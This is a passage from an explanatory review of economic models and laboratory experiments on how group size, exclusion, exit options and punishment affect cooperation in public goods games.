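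Foresight alone isn't enough for this result, since the players in Buso and colleagues' model also look ahead. In that model, a player who joins early can't require later players to join too. In Ray and Vohra's model, six players can commit all at once, so none has to worry that the others will take advantage of her commitment.

Ray and Vohra also assume that a coalition can't expand once it has formed, which is why one free-rider remains. Otherwise, the nine contributors could pay the outsider to join and still be better off, since ten contributors would earn 40 in total, while nine contributors and one outsider earn 37. Ray and Vohra point out that such payments wouldn't help if players could expect them from the start, because each of the ten would want to be the one who is paid.

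### Patience and group size

In the next two models, players don't choose a group size, but the models show at which sizes cooperation could last if they did. *On the Size and Structure of Group Cooperation* (Haag and Lagunoff, 2003) studies groups whose members differ in patience. In each round, members choose how much to cooperate, from not at all to fully, and everyone sees what the others do. If anyone cooperates less than she is supposed to, everyone stops cooperating for good. A member's discount factor, δ, is what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth to her now.

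A member's payoff is the sum of what she would earn in a two-person game with each of the others, so group size by itself doesn't make defection more tempting. In slides on the paper, Pardo (2011) uses a game in which two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn nothing. If only one cooperates, she loses 1 and the defector earns 4. If the other members cooperate at an average level of q, the most that a member will cooperate is

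p = 4δq/(1 + q),

or fully if this is more than 1. Beyond this level, the gain from defecting once would outweigh the loss of all future cooperation.

Group size matters when members differ in patience. If all members are equally patient, p equals q and the formula gives the same result for any group size. The table shows the highest average level of cooperation that a group can sustain.

| Discount factors | Pair | Group of four | Very large group |
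|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 for everyone | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 for half, 0.3 for the other half | 55% | 58% | 60% |
| 0.75 for half, 0.25 for the other half | 75% | 72% | 71% |

In the second row, the patient member of a pair has an impatient partner, who cooperates less than she does. In a group of four, she has one patient companion and two impatient ones. Her companions are more cooperative on average, so she has more to lose by defecting and can cooperate more. The impatient members now have slightly less cooperative companions, but they react less because they care less about the future. In the third row, the patient members already cooperate fully, so better companions can't make them cooperate more, and only the negative effect on the impatient members remains.

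Haag and Lagunoff prove that larger groups can cooperate more on average if, among other conditions, the members who don't cooperate fully are patient enough. They also prove that differences in patience reduce cooperation when average patience stays the same. Larger groups can therefore recover some of the cooperation lost to these differences, but they can't cooperate more than a group of any size whose members all have the average patience.

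These figures are also only the best a group could do, because everyone defecting forever is an equilibrium too. Haag and Lagunoff add that it is probably less realistic in larger groups to assume that everyone can see what everyone else does.

### A norm among strangers

Members of a larger population may instead meet in different groups each time. In Duffy and Xie's model, players who see a defection defect from then on, and this punishment spreads faster when groups are larger. For the norm to last, the temptation to defect must be neither too strong nor too weak. If it is too weak, players who see a defection may keep cooperating to slow the spread of defection, and so fail to carry out the punishment that was meant to deter the first defector.

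Duffy and Xie calculated both limits for a population of twelve. They scaled payoffs so that full cooperation always earns each player 1. Their conditions hold when the gain from defecting in a single round falls within the range given in the table.

| Group size | Discount factor 0.5 | Discount factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 to 0.14 | 0.29 to 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.07 to 0.24 | 0.15 to 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.05 to 0.30 | 0.09 to 0.82 |
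| 6 | 0.003 to 0.36 | 0.005 to 0.85 |
| 12 | 0 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.90 |

The range widens at both ends as groups grow. In a pair, a player who has seen a defection can delay its spread by still cooperating with her next partner. In a group of six, the other defectors are already spreading defection, so one player's cooperation makes little difference. When the group includes the whole population, everyone sees the first defection, and nobody can slow its spread.

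Larger groups do better here partly because the gain from defecting stays the same as groups grow. In the linear public goods game with r = 3, this gain rises with group size. On Duffy and Xie's scale, it is 0.11 in groups of four, 0.20 in groups of six and 0.27 in groups of twelve. With a discount factor of 0.3, the norm can last only if the gain is no higher than 0.14, 0.19 and 0.30 respectively, so it could last in groups of four and twelve but not in groups of six. Punishment is faster in larger groups, which makes up for the greater temptation in groups of twelve but not in groups of six.

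### Which assumptions change the group size

The ten-player game with a return of 0.4 makes it possible to compare the assumptions directly.

| What players can do | Number who contribute |
|---|---|
| Play once without an agreement | 0 |
| Join a binding coalition, taking others' membership as given | 3 |
| The same, if they dislike earning less than others as described above | 5 |
| Propose coalitions that bind everyone named, and predict how the rest will regroup | 9 |
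| Exclude anyone who doesn't contribute | 10 |

Binding agreements make cooperation possible, but on their own they support only a small coalition. Foresight makes the coalition larger if several players can commit at the same time, but if they have to commit one by one, it mainly helps the first players avoid contributing.

Exclusion can increase the number of contributors when people would otherwise free-ride, and limit membership when too many would otherwise join. In the public goods game, a player who would earn nothing extra outside the coalition has a reason to join, and members want her to because each new contributor adds 0.4 to every member's payoff. In the swimming-pool example, exclusion keeps the club at 30 members, whereas free entry would bring in all 50 people.

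Small size also has a different role here than in the model by Powers and colleagues. Their cooperators do well in small groups because each gets back a large share of what she contributes. In the ten-player game, the return on a contribution is 0.4 whatever the coalition's size. The coalition has three members because two would gain nothing by contributing and a fourth would rather free-ride.

Eriksson and Lindgren's conditional cooperators come closer to this result without any foresight. In the earlier example with groups of seven, they cooperate only if at least three players do, and a coalition of rational players would also have three members. But in the evolutionary model the number of conditional cooperators in each group is random, and only 14% of the population ends up cooperating. If rational players formed a coalition of three in every group, 43% would cooperate. They would first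 have to agree on who joins the coalition, since each player would rather be one of the four who don't cooperate.

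## Experiments in which people choose which group to join

Selfish players should neither contribute to a linear public good nor pay to change groups if they know when the game will end and can't make binding agreements or exclude anyone. In *Mobility and Cooperation*, Ehrhart and Keser (1999) tested this prediction with 90 students in Karlsruhe. The students contributed about half of their money and kept changing groups throughout the experiment.

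### Cooperators leave and free-riders follow

The students played in populations of nine for 30 rounds, starting in three groups of three. Before each later round, a player could stay, or pay 5 units to join another group or start a new one. Players could see the size and total contributions of every group, but not what any other player had given.

Each player had 10 units per round. A contributed unit returned 0.6 to each member of a group of three and 0.33 to each member of a group of nine. The total return per unit still rose with group size, from 1.8 to 3, so the players would have earned the most if all nine had formed one group and contributed everything. The table shows what happens when free-riders join three players who contribute everything.

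| Free-riders who have joined | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | – |
| 1 | 16.5 | 26.5 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 23.5 |
| 6 | 10 | 20 |

A free-rider earns 10 in a group where nobody contributes, so she gains by joining the contributors, even after paying the fee and even if five other free-riders have already joined. By then, the contributors earn no more than they would if nobody in the population contributed.

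Leaving is risky for a contributor. Suppose three free-riders have joined a group of three contributors, and one contributor leaves to found a new group. If she contributes everything while she is alone, she earns 7, or 2 after the fee, instead of 13.5. If the other two contributors follow in the next round, she earns 18 per round from then on and recovers her loss within three rounds. If nobody follows, or if the free-riders come too, she may never recover it.

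Players founded 32 new groups in the whole experiment, and in 21 of them the founder contributed everything while still alone. Ehrhart and Keser interpret this as a signal to other cooperators, since the contribution benefited nobody else and cost the founder money. Founding a group was rare, however, as only about three of the 41 moves in an average population created a new one.

Groups with high contributions attracted new members, but contributions then fell and people left. High contributors moved about as often as low contributors, but they tended to leave larger groups for smaller ones. Ehrhart and Keser conclude that cooperators kept moving to get away from free-riders, who kept following them. The average group had 4.6 members, but group sizes kept changing. All nine players were in a single group in about 7 of the 30 rounds.

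Contributions averaged 5.17 of the 10 units and declined only slightly over time. Players earned about 17 per round, compared with 10 if nobody had contributed and 30 if all nine had contributed everything in one group. The experiment had no treatment with fixed groups, so it isn't clear how much of this cooperation was due to free movement. It is also unclear what the cooperators were fleeing, because each new member lowered the return on contributions whether or not he contributed.

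### Crowding or free-riders

Robbett (2015), in *Community dynamics in the lab*, separated the two motives by running a similar game with and without crowding. Nine people took part in each of her 18 sessions and could move among six locations for 65 periods. Five, the High Types, benefited greatly from the public good. The other four, the Low Types, got back 0.15 of each unit that anyone contributed in their location. In half of the sessions, the High Types' return fell by 0.08 with every additional member. In the other half, it was 0.8 in any group of two or more.

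Suppose the five High Types each contribute all 25 of their units in one place, and the Low Types then join them without contributing. What each High Type receives from the public good falls from 85 to 45 with crowding, but stays at 100 without it.

| | With crowding | Without crowding |
|---|---|---|
| High Types' average contribution (of 25) | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| Low Types' average contribution (of 25) | 2.5 | 3.2 |
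| Moves, as a share of opportunities | 19.5% | 10.5% |
| Average community size | about 4 | about 7 |
| Share of the possible gain achieved | 19% | 21% |

Players moved 46% less without crowding, and Robbett attributes that share of the movement to crowding. She suspects that much of the rest came from a dislike of living with people who don't contribute. Even without crowding, High Types tended to leave large communities for small ones, and they made 54 of the 73 moves into empty locations.

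However, the averages combine two kinds of session. In four of the nine sessions without crowding, people moved about as much as they did with crowding. In the other five, they mostly stayed together in one community, and anyone who left usually came back. Total contributions rose from 49 units in the last period before a community of nine broke up to 66.5 in the first period after it re-formed. Some departures may therefore have worked as a protest rather than as a search for better company.

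The High Types did not earn more by moving. Without crowding, each additional move was associated with a loss of 92 units in total earnings, about twice what a player typically earned in a period. This is only a correlation, and people in uncooperative sessions would have had both lower earnings and more reason to move. Still, it makes it less likely that the High Types moved purely for money.

Robbett also tested whether entry fees would keep the types apart. Entry cost 5 units at three of the locations and 15 at the other three. With crowding, High Types made up about three quarters of those who entered the expensive locations, and contributions there averaged 11.7 units, compared with 5.8 elsewhere. But the expensive communities lasted no longer than the cheap ones. One likely reason is that people pay the fee only once and then have the same incentive to free-ride as they would anywhere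 else.

### Declining to play

Players in the optional public goods game have no other group to join, so they can escape defectors only by staying out. In the model, the population cycles from cooperators to defectors to loners and back. In *Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game*, Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2003) looked for this cycle among 280 biology students in 20 groups of 14.

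In each of 57 rounds, a computer picked six of the 14 and offered them a choice between a fixed €1.25 and a public goods game with r = 3.6, in which contributing cost €1.25. During the first seven rounds, the experimenters displayed false results that made one strategy look the most common. In round eight, as the model predicts, people tended to stay out if defectors had looked the most common, contribute if loners had, and defect if cooperators had. Over the last 50 rounds, which used real results, the most common strategy changed in the predicted order more often than in the opposite order.

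| | Model | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Players who stay out | 42% | 33% |
| Contributors among those who play | 38% | 43% |
| Contributors' average payoff | €1.25 | €1.32 |
| Defectors' average payoff | €1.25 | €1.46 |

Because fewer people stayed out than predicted, the groups that played had about four members on average. This is slightly more than 3.6, the size at which contributing and defecting are equally profitable, which is consistent with defectors earning more. People had to decide whether to contribute before they knew how many others were playing, so they could respond only to the group size they expected.

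Semmann and colleagues conclude that the option to sit out sustains substantial cooperation. But everyone in their experiment had this option, so they couldn't compare it with compulsory play. Boun My and Chalvignac (2010) made that comparison in groups of five playing 20 rounds. According to Guido and colleagues, the option had little effect on average contributions in that experiment, although there was some evidence that contributions fell more slowly when sitting out paid better.

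The timing of the decision seems to matter more. Nosenzo and Tufano (2017) studied pairs who played once. People who chose whether to take part before anyone had contributed gave no more than people who had to play. When people could withdraw after seeing what their partner had contributed, contributions more than doubled. The threat of losing a partner therefore raised contributions much more than any tendency of cooperators to volunteer.

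Experiments also differ in who stays out. Orbell and Dawes (1993) found that defectors in a two-person Prisoner's Dilemma expected their partners to defect and therefore tended not to play, which left a more cooperative set of players. In an experiment by Yamagishi (1988), teams of three shared the earnings from a decoding task equally, and the most productive members were more likely to leave and work for themselves. An exit option can therefore improve a group if people differ mainly in how much they trust others, but weaken it if they differ mainly in how much they can contribute.

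### Paying for better company

Robbett's entry fees were the same for everyone, but other experimenters have looked for costs that cooperators mind less than free-riders do. Brekke, Hauge and colleagues (2009), in *Playing with the Good Guys*, offered 87 students in Oslo a choice between two types of group. Members of blue groups received an extra 50 Norwegian kroner per round, while in red groups that money went to the Red Cross instead. All groups had three members, who each had 60 kroner to contribute or keep, and the experimenters doubled their contributions.

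A little over a third of the students chose red groups. In the first ten rounds, when groups stayed together, they contributed about 15 kroner more per round than members of blue groups. Contributions fell over those rounds by 9 kroner in red groups and 24 in blue ones. In 20 further rounds, when people chose again before each round, members of red groups contributed 21 kroner more per round.

Free-riders had little reason to follow. With a gap of 21 kroner in contributions, a free-rider who switched from a blue group to a red one would gain 28 kroner per round from her companions' higher contributions but lose the 50 that went to charity. The switch would be profitable only if each of her two companions contributed at least 37.5 kroner more than members of blue groups did. Red groups never became this cooperative, so their members were in effect giving up money to have more cooperative companions,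 to support the charity, or both.

Most students switched between red and blue at least once during the last 20 rounds, and the same person contributed about 12 kroner more in a red group than in a blue one. More than half of the 21-kroner gap between the groups therefore seems to be a response to the group a person was in. Those who chose red at first had contributed somewhat more in an earlier one-shot game, but this difference was not statistically significant. The donation may have appealed more to people who were willing to cooperate if others did than to people who would cooperate regardless.

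The donation itself was essential. Guido and colleagues describe another treatment in which members of red groups gave up the extra money but nobody donated it. Hardly anyone chose those groups, and cooperation broke down.

Yet simply wasting money can also sort people. In *Endogenous group formation via unproductive costs*, Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues (2013) let people reduce their earnings on money they didn't contribute. In an ordinary public goods game, each unit a player keeps is worth 1 to her. Here each player proposed a value between 0.55 and 0.95. The experimenters grouped the four players with the highest proposals, then the next four, and so on, and set the value in each group to the average of its members' proposals.

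Unlike the waste that people refused in Oslo, this waste affects only those who keep their money. If each player has 10 units, someone who keeps everything loses 4 units by moving from a group with a value of 0.95 to one with 0.55, while someone who contributes everything loses nothing. More cooperative people did propose lower values, and so ended up in groups together.

A free-rider might still find such a group attractive. If each contributed unit returns 0.4 to every member, he would recover the 4 units once the other three members together contributed 10 more than the others in his old group had. Each game in the experiment lasted only one round, so free-riders could not learn how well other groups were doing and then join them. Ehrhart and Keser's players could do so because they saw that information and played for 30 rounds.

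Contributions are also higher in these groups because members give up less by contributing. With a return of 0.4, contributing a unit costs a player 0.6 when a kept unit is worth its full value, but only 0.15 when it is worth 0.55. Aimone and colleagues therefore distinguish the effect of sorting people from the effect of players substituting contributions for private use. They also ran three sessions with random groups, and Guido and colleagues conclude from the comparison that the success depended on the signal people sent by choosing the sacrifice.

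Sorting also works better when players are very likely to meet others who made the same choice. Grimm and Mengel (2009) varied how likely this was in an experiment where people chose repeatedly between two versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, one with a smaller gain from defecting. When it was very likely, between 35% and 60% of people chose the version with the smaller gain and mostly cooperated, while those who chose the other version almost never cooperated. When it was less likely, a player could give up part of the gain and still meet a defector who had chosen the other version.

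### Moving to groups that punish

The experiments so far protect cooperators by keeping free-riders away. In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions*, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) instead let free-riders in. In each of 30 rounds, 84 people chose between a group whose members could reward or punish one another and a group whose members could do neither. To punish someone, a member paid 1 unit, and the person punished lost 3.

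Only a third of the people chose the punishing group in the first round. Guido and colleagues report that more than half of these were high contributors, and three quarters of the high contributors used punishment. Just 5% of the people in this group were free-riders, compared with 44% in the other group. Free-riders in the other group earned more at first, which drew people away from the punishing group. As contributions in the other group collapsed, people moved back and began to contribute much more. Even former free-riders ended up contributing everything, and members rarely needed to punish anyone.

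By the end, almost the whole population was in the punishing group. Free-riders had followed the cooperators, as in Ehrhart and Keser's experiment, but this time the cooperators did not need to leave. This produced a large cooperative group, even though members of larger groups normally have less reason to contribute in this game.

People can take a while to see the advantages of a group that allows punishment. Gürerk (2013) showed some participants a report on contributions, punishments and earnings in an earlier experiment. More of them joined the punishing group from the start, and eventually everyone did. Participants who learned only which groups earlier players had chosen were less willing to join it, which suggests that people weren't just copying a popular choice.

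People are less willing to join a group with punishment when they can't tell who deserves it. Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016) let people choose between a group with no punishment, one where members could punish each other, and one where a single randomly chosen member could punish. When everyone saw the others' contributions accurately, most chose the group where members could punish each other. When the information was right only half of the time, most chose the group without punishment.

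Cobo-Reyes, Katz and Meraglia, in *Endogenous Sanctioning Institutions and Migration Patterns*, asked whether people would still migrate if they could change the rules of the group they were in. In each of 50 sessions, ten people started in two groups of five, and everyone earned more from the public good in their starting group than they would in the other. A group with sanctions charged each member 15 tokens per round and took away 80% of anything the member kept.

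With these sanctions, group size has little effect on the decision to contribute. A kept token is worth only 0.2. For someone in her original group, a contributed token returns 0.45 when the group has five members and 0.23 even when it has all ten people. For someone who has moved from the other group, contributing is better than keeping in groups of up to nine.

In half of the sessions, one group always had sanctions and the other never did. On average, less than 73% of people were in their original group, and most people gathered in the group with sanctions. In the other sessions, people voted on their current group's rules every five rounds. By the end, 62% voted for sanctions. On average, 83% of people in these sessions were in their original group. Contributions were similar in both treatments, but with voting, the groups were closer in size and people in the group that started without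 sanctions earned more.

Large groups were no longer attractive because the multiplication factor stopped rising at five members. With full contributions and sanctions, a player would earn 97.5 tokens in her original group of five, but only 80 if she moved and all ten people were in one group. In the treatment without voting, the groups became unequal because people were looking for better rules, and few seem to have wanted a larger group for its own sake.

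### Self-chosen and experimenter-made groups

If freedom to choose helps cooperators find each other, people should contribute more in groups they choose than in groups an experimenter forms. To test this, Guido and colleagues pooled data from 12 of the experimental papers on group formation, covering 303 groups and 1,164 people. They classified the groups in seven of the papers as self-chosen. In the other five, the experimenters sorted people into groups.

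People contributed an average of 56% of their money in groups they chose and 60% in groups the experimenters formed. In a statistical model that allows for differences between papers, sessions and groups, the gap shrinks to less than one percentage point. Cooperators were no more likely to be in a group with a cooperative majority when people chose their groups.

The meta-analysis compares people who sort themselves with people whom an experimenter has sorted, often using good information about how cooperative they are, so choosing may still have an effect. Gächter and Thöni (2005), for instance, ranked people by their contributions in an earlier one-shot game, then grouped the top three, the next three, and so on. People in these groups contributed 13.9 units on average, compared with 9.5 in randomly formed groups.

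An average over all groups can also hide much of the effect of sorting. When cooperators leave to form their own groups, contributions may rise there and fall among the free-riders left behind. In Brekke and colleagues' red and blue groups, for example, contributions changed very differently over time, but the meta-analysis counts both as self-chosen.

With so few papers, the estimates are also imprecise. The margin of error is roughly ten percentage points in either direction for the difference in contributions, and about 20 points for the chance that a cooperator is in a cooperative group. The data therefore rule out a very large advantage for either method, but not differences that would matter in practice.

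Another weakness of the measure of matching is that it can hardly distinguish good sorting from random grouping, though it can detect cooperators who end up in groups made up mostly of free-riders. Guido and colleagues count people as cooperators if they contributed more than half of their money in the first round, which about 68% did. If a cooperator joins two people at random, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of them is also a cooperator, which is enough to give the group a cooperative majority. Perfect sorting could raise this figure by only ten percentage points.

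Punishment makes it harder to compare self-chosen groups with experimenter-made ones. The option to punish was associated with contributions about 7 points higher in experimenter-made groups, which was not statistically significant, and more than 50 points higher in self-chosen groups. Part of this difference is because free-riders avoid groups that allow punishment. Contributions in groups without punishment were about 35 points lower when people could have joined a group with punishment in the same session. People who began as free-riders also contributed far more in self-chosen groups with punishment.

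Contributions appear to hold up better over time in self-chosen groups, but the experiments also differ in length. Those with experimenter-made groups had all ended by round 20, most of them after only ten or 15 rounds. All the data after round 20 come from the two papers by Gürerk and his colleagues and the one by Nicklisch and colleagues. In all three, people could move to a group that punished.

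These are also the only three of the 12 papers in which the return on a contribution varied with group size. In the other four papers with self-chosen groups, groups had three or four members on average and the return was fixed. Neither Ehrhart and Keser's experiment nor Robbett's is in the pooled data. The meta-analysis therefore provides almost no evidence on free movement between groups of different sizes when nobody can punish.

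It does find that, when the return per unit was the same, contributions were about 3.6 percentage points higher for each additional group member. Group size may cause some of this increase, since each contribution benefits more people in a larger group. But when people can move, successful groups grow, so the larger size may instead be a result of cooperation.

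## Experiments in which members decide how large the group becomes

Experimenters can test whether size itself affects cooperation by assigning people to groups of different sizes. The results depend heavily on how payoffs change as a group grows. The way payoffs change also determines what members can gain when they control the group's size themselves.

### Assigned sizes

In *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, Barcelo and Capraro (2015) had people play one of two games online, a single time. In the public goods game, each player had 10 cents, and every cent contributed paid half a cent to each member of the group. In the n-person Prisoner's Dilemma, a player could keep 10 cents or give them up so that the other players shared 30 cents.

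| | Public goods game, 4 players | Public goods game, 40 players | Prisoner's Dilemma, 2 players | Prisoner's Dilemma, 11 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each player earns if all cooperate fully | 20 cents | 200 cents | 30 cents | 30 cents |
| The others' total gain from one full cooperator | 15 cents | 195 cents | 30 cents | 30 cents |
| Cooperation | 39% | 69% | 41% | 26% |

The last row gives the share of money that people contributed in the public goods game and the share of people who cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

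In the public goods game, a full contribution costs the contributor 5 cents at either size, but it benefits the others 13 times as much in the larger group. Anyone who cares about the others' earnings therefore has more reason to contribute there. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither the cost nor the total benefit changes with group size. Barcelo and Capraro conclude that size in itself makes people less cooperative, and that larger groups can do better only if size also makes cooperation more rewarding. The evidence for the negative effect is weaker than the evidence for the positive one, since it comes from about 75 people at each size and is only just statistically significant.

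In *Cooperation in Small Groups*, Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013) found that increasing group size could raise or lower cooperation in the public goods game. The 364 students played ten rounds in fixed groups and saw what each member contributed.

| Return to each member per unit | Group size | Contributions in the first round | Average over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 40% | 11% |
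| 0.3 | 8 | 52% | 23% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 77% | 72% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 71% | 55% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 74% | 65% |
| 0.75 | 8 | 77% | 49% |

With a return of 0.3, a contributed unit costs the contributor 0.7 and gives the others a total of 0.9 in a group of four, but 2.1 in a group of eight. The larger groups contributed more from the start. With a return of 0.75, people began by contributing more than 70% at every group size, so size had less room to raise contributions. Contributions then stayed fairly stable in pairs until the last round, but fell steadily in groups of eight.

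One possible reason is that a single free-rider can discourage members who cooperate only if others do. If one person in ten never cooperates, 81% of pairs but only 43% of groups of eight contain no such person. Nosenzo and colleagues expected the negative effect mainly in very small groups, but with the high return they also found some evidence of it between groups of four and eight.

The effect of group size depended similarly on the return in a 1994 experiment by Isaac, Walker and Williams, whose data Nosenzo and colleagues reanalyse. With a return of 0.3, contributions averaged 18% in groups of four and 44% in groups of 40. With a return of 0.75, they averaged 43% in groups of four and 39% in groups of 40.

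Other goods become more valuable as a group grows, but only up to a point. Barcelo and Capraro show that, for these goods, their theory predicts the most cooperation at an intermediate group size. They cite a field study of China's Wolong Nature Reserve, where households put the most effort into monitoring when the number of households was intermediate.

### Consent to enter or leave

Members can control a group's size by controlling entry. In *Endogenous Group Formation*, Ahn, Isaac and Salmon (2008) compared free movement, restricted entry and restricted exit. The rules significantly affected individual behavior and group performance, but none came close to full efficiency. In *Endogenous Group Formation and Public Goods Provision*, Charness and Yang (2008) note that average earnings under the best of these rules were only 42.5% of the maximum.

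A second experiment, *Coming and going* (Ahn, Isaac and Salmon, 2009), used a public good subject to crowding, like Buchanan's swimming pool. In groups of a given size, people contributed more when entry was restricted. Among groups with the same average contribution, those with restricted entry came closer to the best size. Control over entry therefore seems to help groups avoid crowding as well as keep out free-riders.

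### Exclusion, exit and mergers

Charness and Yang gave members more control. Nine people began in three groups of three, and each had 25 tokens per period. After every three periods, they learned the average contribution of each member of their own group and how much the other groups had contributed. Anyone could then leave, and those who stayed could expel a member by majority vote. Finally, groups and single players voted on whether to merge. A merger required approval from at least 60% of the members on each side. Expelled players could join another group or return to their old one. After 15 periods and four rounds of voting, most participants began again in new groups with new identification numbers.

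In one version, the total return on a contributed token rose from 1.46 in a group of three to 2.58 in a group of nine. In the other, it reached 1.6 in a group of four and did not rise further in larger groups. In both versions, each member's share of the return fell as the group grew.

| | Return keeps rising | Return capped at four members |
|---|---|---|
| Each earns if all nine form one group and contribute everything | 64 | 40 |
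| Votes after which the largest group had at least five members | 96% | 35% |
| Contributions while another vote was still to come | 91% | 84% |
| Groups of four or more that lost nobody at the next vote | 78% | 43% |

With the rising return, two thirds of the votes led to a group of seven or more. With the cap, half of the votes led to a largest group of four, and the other five people usually split into a group of three and a pair. Everyone could have earned 40 if the players had split into a group of four and a group of five, but they never did.

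For comparison, Charness and Yang ran fixed groups with the same rising return. People contributed 52% in groups of three, 37% in groups of six and 22% in groups of nine. Players who formed groups of nine themselves contributed nearly 100% while another vote was still to come. Better partners can't explain this difference, because a group of nine includes the whole population.

The threat of exclusion explains it better. Contributions collapsed after the last vote, and 46% of players contributed nothing in the final period. Many people also raised their contributions while they could still be expelled. By Charness and Yang's count, 39 of the 117 participants started with low contributions and later contributed almost everything. If expulsion had been permanent, the groups would have lost many of these people.

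Exclusion is also a greater threat when large groups are more productive. If a selfish player in a fully cooperative group free-rides before the last vote, the others will expel her. If she contributes, she can stay and free-ride after the vote, when the others may also contribute less. In a group of nine with the rising return, she does better by waiting to free-ride if she expects the others to contribute at least 31% of their tokens after the vote. The minimum is 50% in a group of four, and 58% in a group of nine with the capped return. So a larger group can make cooperation easier to sustain, provided its members have more to lose by being left out.

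### Voting on growth

Charness and Yang's players could expel a newcomer they regretted admitting. Ranehill, Schneider and Weber (2014), in *Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry*, studied growth that members couldn't reverse. They divided 252 students in Zurich into sets of six, who played together for one period. The top two contributors in each set then formed a pair, and the other four formed a separate group. Over the next ten periods, members of the pairs contributed about 16 of their 20 units, and members of the groups of four contributed about 5.

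People then moved from the group of four into the pair. In one condition, all four moved at once. In another, one person moved every second period. In a third, current members, including those already admitted, voted in each of seven periods on how many people to admit. The median vote set the number, and a computer picked the newcomers at random.

If everyone contributes everything, each person earns 26 in a pair and 40 in a group of six. But each member's return per contributed unit falls from 0.66 to 0.33, so members lose when a newcomer contributes too little. The first admission is the riskiest. If the existing members contribute everything, the third member has to contribute at least 14 units to leave them no worse off, while the minimum is 12 for the fourth, 10 for the fifth and 8 for the sixth.

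| | All four at once | One at a time | By vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average final group size | 6 | 6 | 4.3 |
| Average contribution just after the growth phase (of 20) | 5.7 | 9.7 | 10.6 |

Slow growth worked better partly because of what members expected. The original pairs reduced their contributions once they knew that four newcomers would arrive together, even before anyone had joined. They gave 10 units in those periods, compared with 15.5 in pairs that expected slow growth. Newcomers also raised their contributions more when they arrived one at a time.

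Ranehill and colleagues suggest that slow growth helps conditional cooperators, who cooperate only if others do, stay optimistic. They simulated the experiment with preferences and beliefs measured in an earlier study, and slow growth led to higher contributions in 579 of 1,000 runs and lower ones in 355.

But slow growth didn't stop cooperation from declining. In the last ten periods, contributions averaged 6.7 units after slow growth and 3.4 after fast growth. There were only 14 sets of six in each condition, and the difference just after the growth phase is marginally significant in a simple comparison of groups.

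When members could vote, six of the 14 groups stopped at three people and only three groups grew to six people. Contributions averaged 15.4 units in the groups of three and 2.8 in the groups of six, but much of this difference existed before anyone voted. The pairs that later stopped at three were contributing 14.7 units towards the end of the ten periods before growth, compared with 5.5 for those that grew to six, so the more cooperative pairs had more to lose by letting people in.

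The voters may still have been too cautious. Members of a group of three who contribute 15.4 units earn 27 each, and a group of six would earn as much if its members contributed only 7 units on average. Ranehill and colleagues conclude that voters missed potential gains. For the original pairs these gains were small, since they earned 28.1 after slow growth. The newcomers gained far more, with earnings rising from about 22 before they moved to about 30 afterwards. Most of the benefit of growth therefore went to people who could not vote until they had joined. After joining, they voted for further growth only 16% of the time, compared with 41% for the original members.

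The groups in Charness and Yang's experiment grew much larger. Members could expel people and knew how much a single player who wanted to join had contributed. They also stood to gain more from growing, since a fully cooperative group of nine earned 64 per person. Any of these differences could explain the larger groups, but being able to expel newcomers at least makes admitting them less risky.

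### Coalitions within a fixed group

Members can also decide how many people will pay for a public good that benefits everyone. In the equilibrium models, three of four selfish players contribute when the return is 0.4. Buso and colleagues tested this with 48 students, who played 12 rounds in changing groups of four. In each round, players decided whether to join a partnership that split its members' contributions equally. All players, including partners, then chose how much to contribute, from 5 to 20 of their 25 units.

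| Number of partners | How often this occurred | Average contribution of partners | Average contribution of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | – | 8.1 |
| 2 | 33% | 14.9 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 25% | 16.0 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 17% | 15.1 | – |

Partnerships reached the predicted size of three only a quarter of the time. The random order in which players joined explains some of this, but applying the same decisions in every possible order would still have produced partnerships of three in only 33% of cases. People were generally more willing to join than the theory predicts. In theory the first player to decide stays out, but first players agreed to join 62% of the time.

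Partners in pairs also contributed more than selfish players would. Each contributed unit costs each partner 0.5 and returns only 0.4, so selfish partners would contribute the minimum. But the loss is small. If both contribute 20 units instead of 5, each loses 3 units while each outsider gains 12. Buso and colleagues suggest that partnerships attract cooperative people and encourage them to respond to each other's willingness to cooperate. Contributions did not decline over the 12 rounds, as they usually do in public goods experiments. But every group had the option of a partnership, so the experiment can't show how much of this was due to the partnerships.

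Larger groups find it much harder to form a coalition when every member has a veto. In *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, Detemple and Kosfeld compared groups of 4, 8 and 12 over 20 rounds. They used a version of Kosfeld and colleagues' game in which willing players vote on a binding commitment to contribute everything. They reduced the return to each member in larger groups so that a coalition of half the group was always just large enough to benefit its members.

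| | 4 players | 8 players | 12 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which a coalition formed | 39% | 15% | 11% |
| Average contribution | 60% | 32% | 24% |
| Everyone was willing to commit (share of proposed coalitions) | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| Approval when at least three quarters, but not all, were willing | 44% | 11% | 13% |

An attempt to form a coalition was thus about 45% more likely to fail with twelve players than with four. Selfish players would have accepted a coalition of half the group at every group size, so money alone can't explain the difference.

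Detemple and Kosfeld found that about a fifth of people always voted against a coalition that included most of the group but not everyone. This share did not differ significantly between group sizes, but a larger coalition is more likely to include at least one such person. If one person in five always objects, the chance that a coalition has no objectors is 51% with three members, 21% with seven and 9% with eleven.

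A veto might still be useful if it persuaded the players outside the coalition to join. In groups of four, after a vote had blocked a coalition of most of the group, 45% of those who had stayed out were willing to join in the next round. In the larger groups, where people blocked more coalitions, only 28% were willing.

### Size or better partners

In most experiments where people can join or leave groups, it is hard to tell whether they care about the group's size or its members. In Ranehill and colleagues' experiment, voters chose only the group's size, but every newcomer came from a group known for low contributions. A vote against growth could therefore mean that the voter wanted a small group or didn't trust the newcomers.

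Charness and Yang come closer to separating the two, because their cap changed the value of group size but not the rules for choosing partners. Groups of five or more became much less common, which suggests that people had sought large groups mainly because those groups paid better. But contributions were also somewhat lower with the cap, so the available partners were not quite the same.

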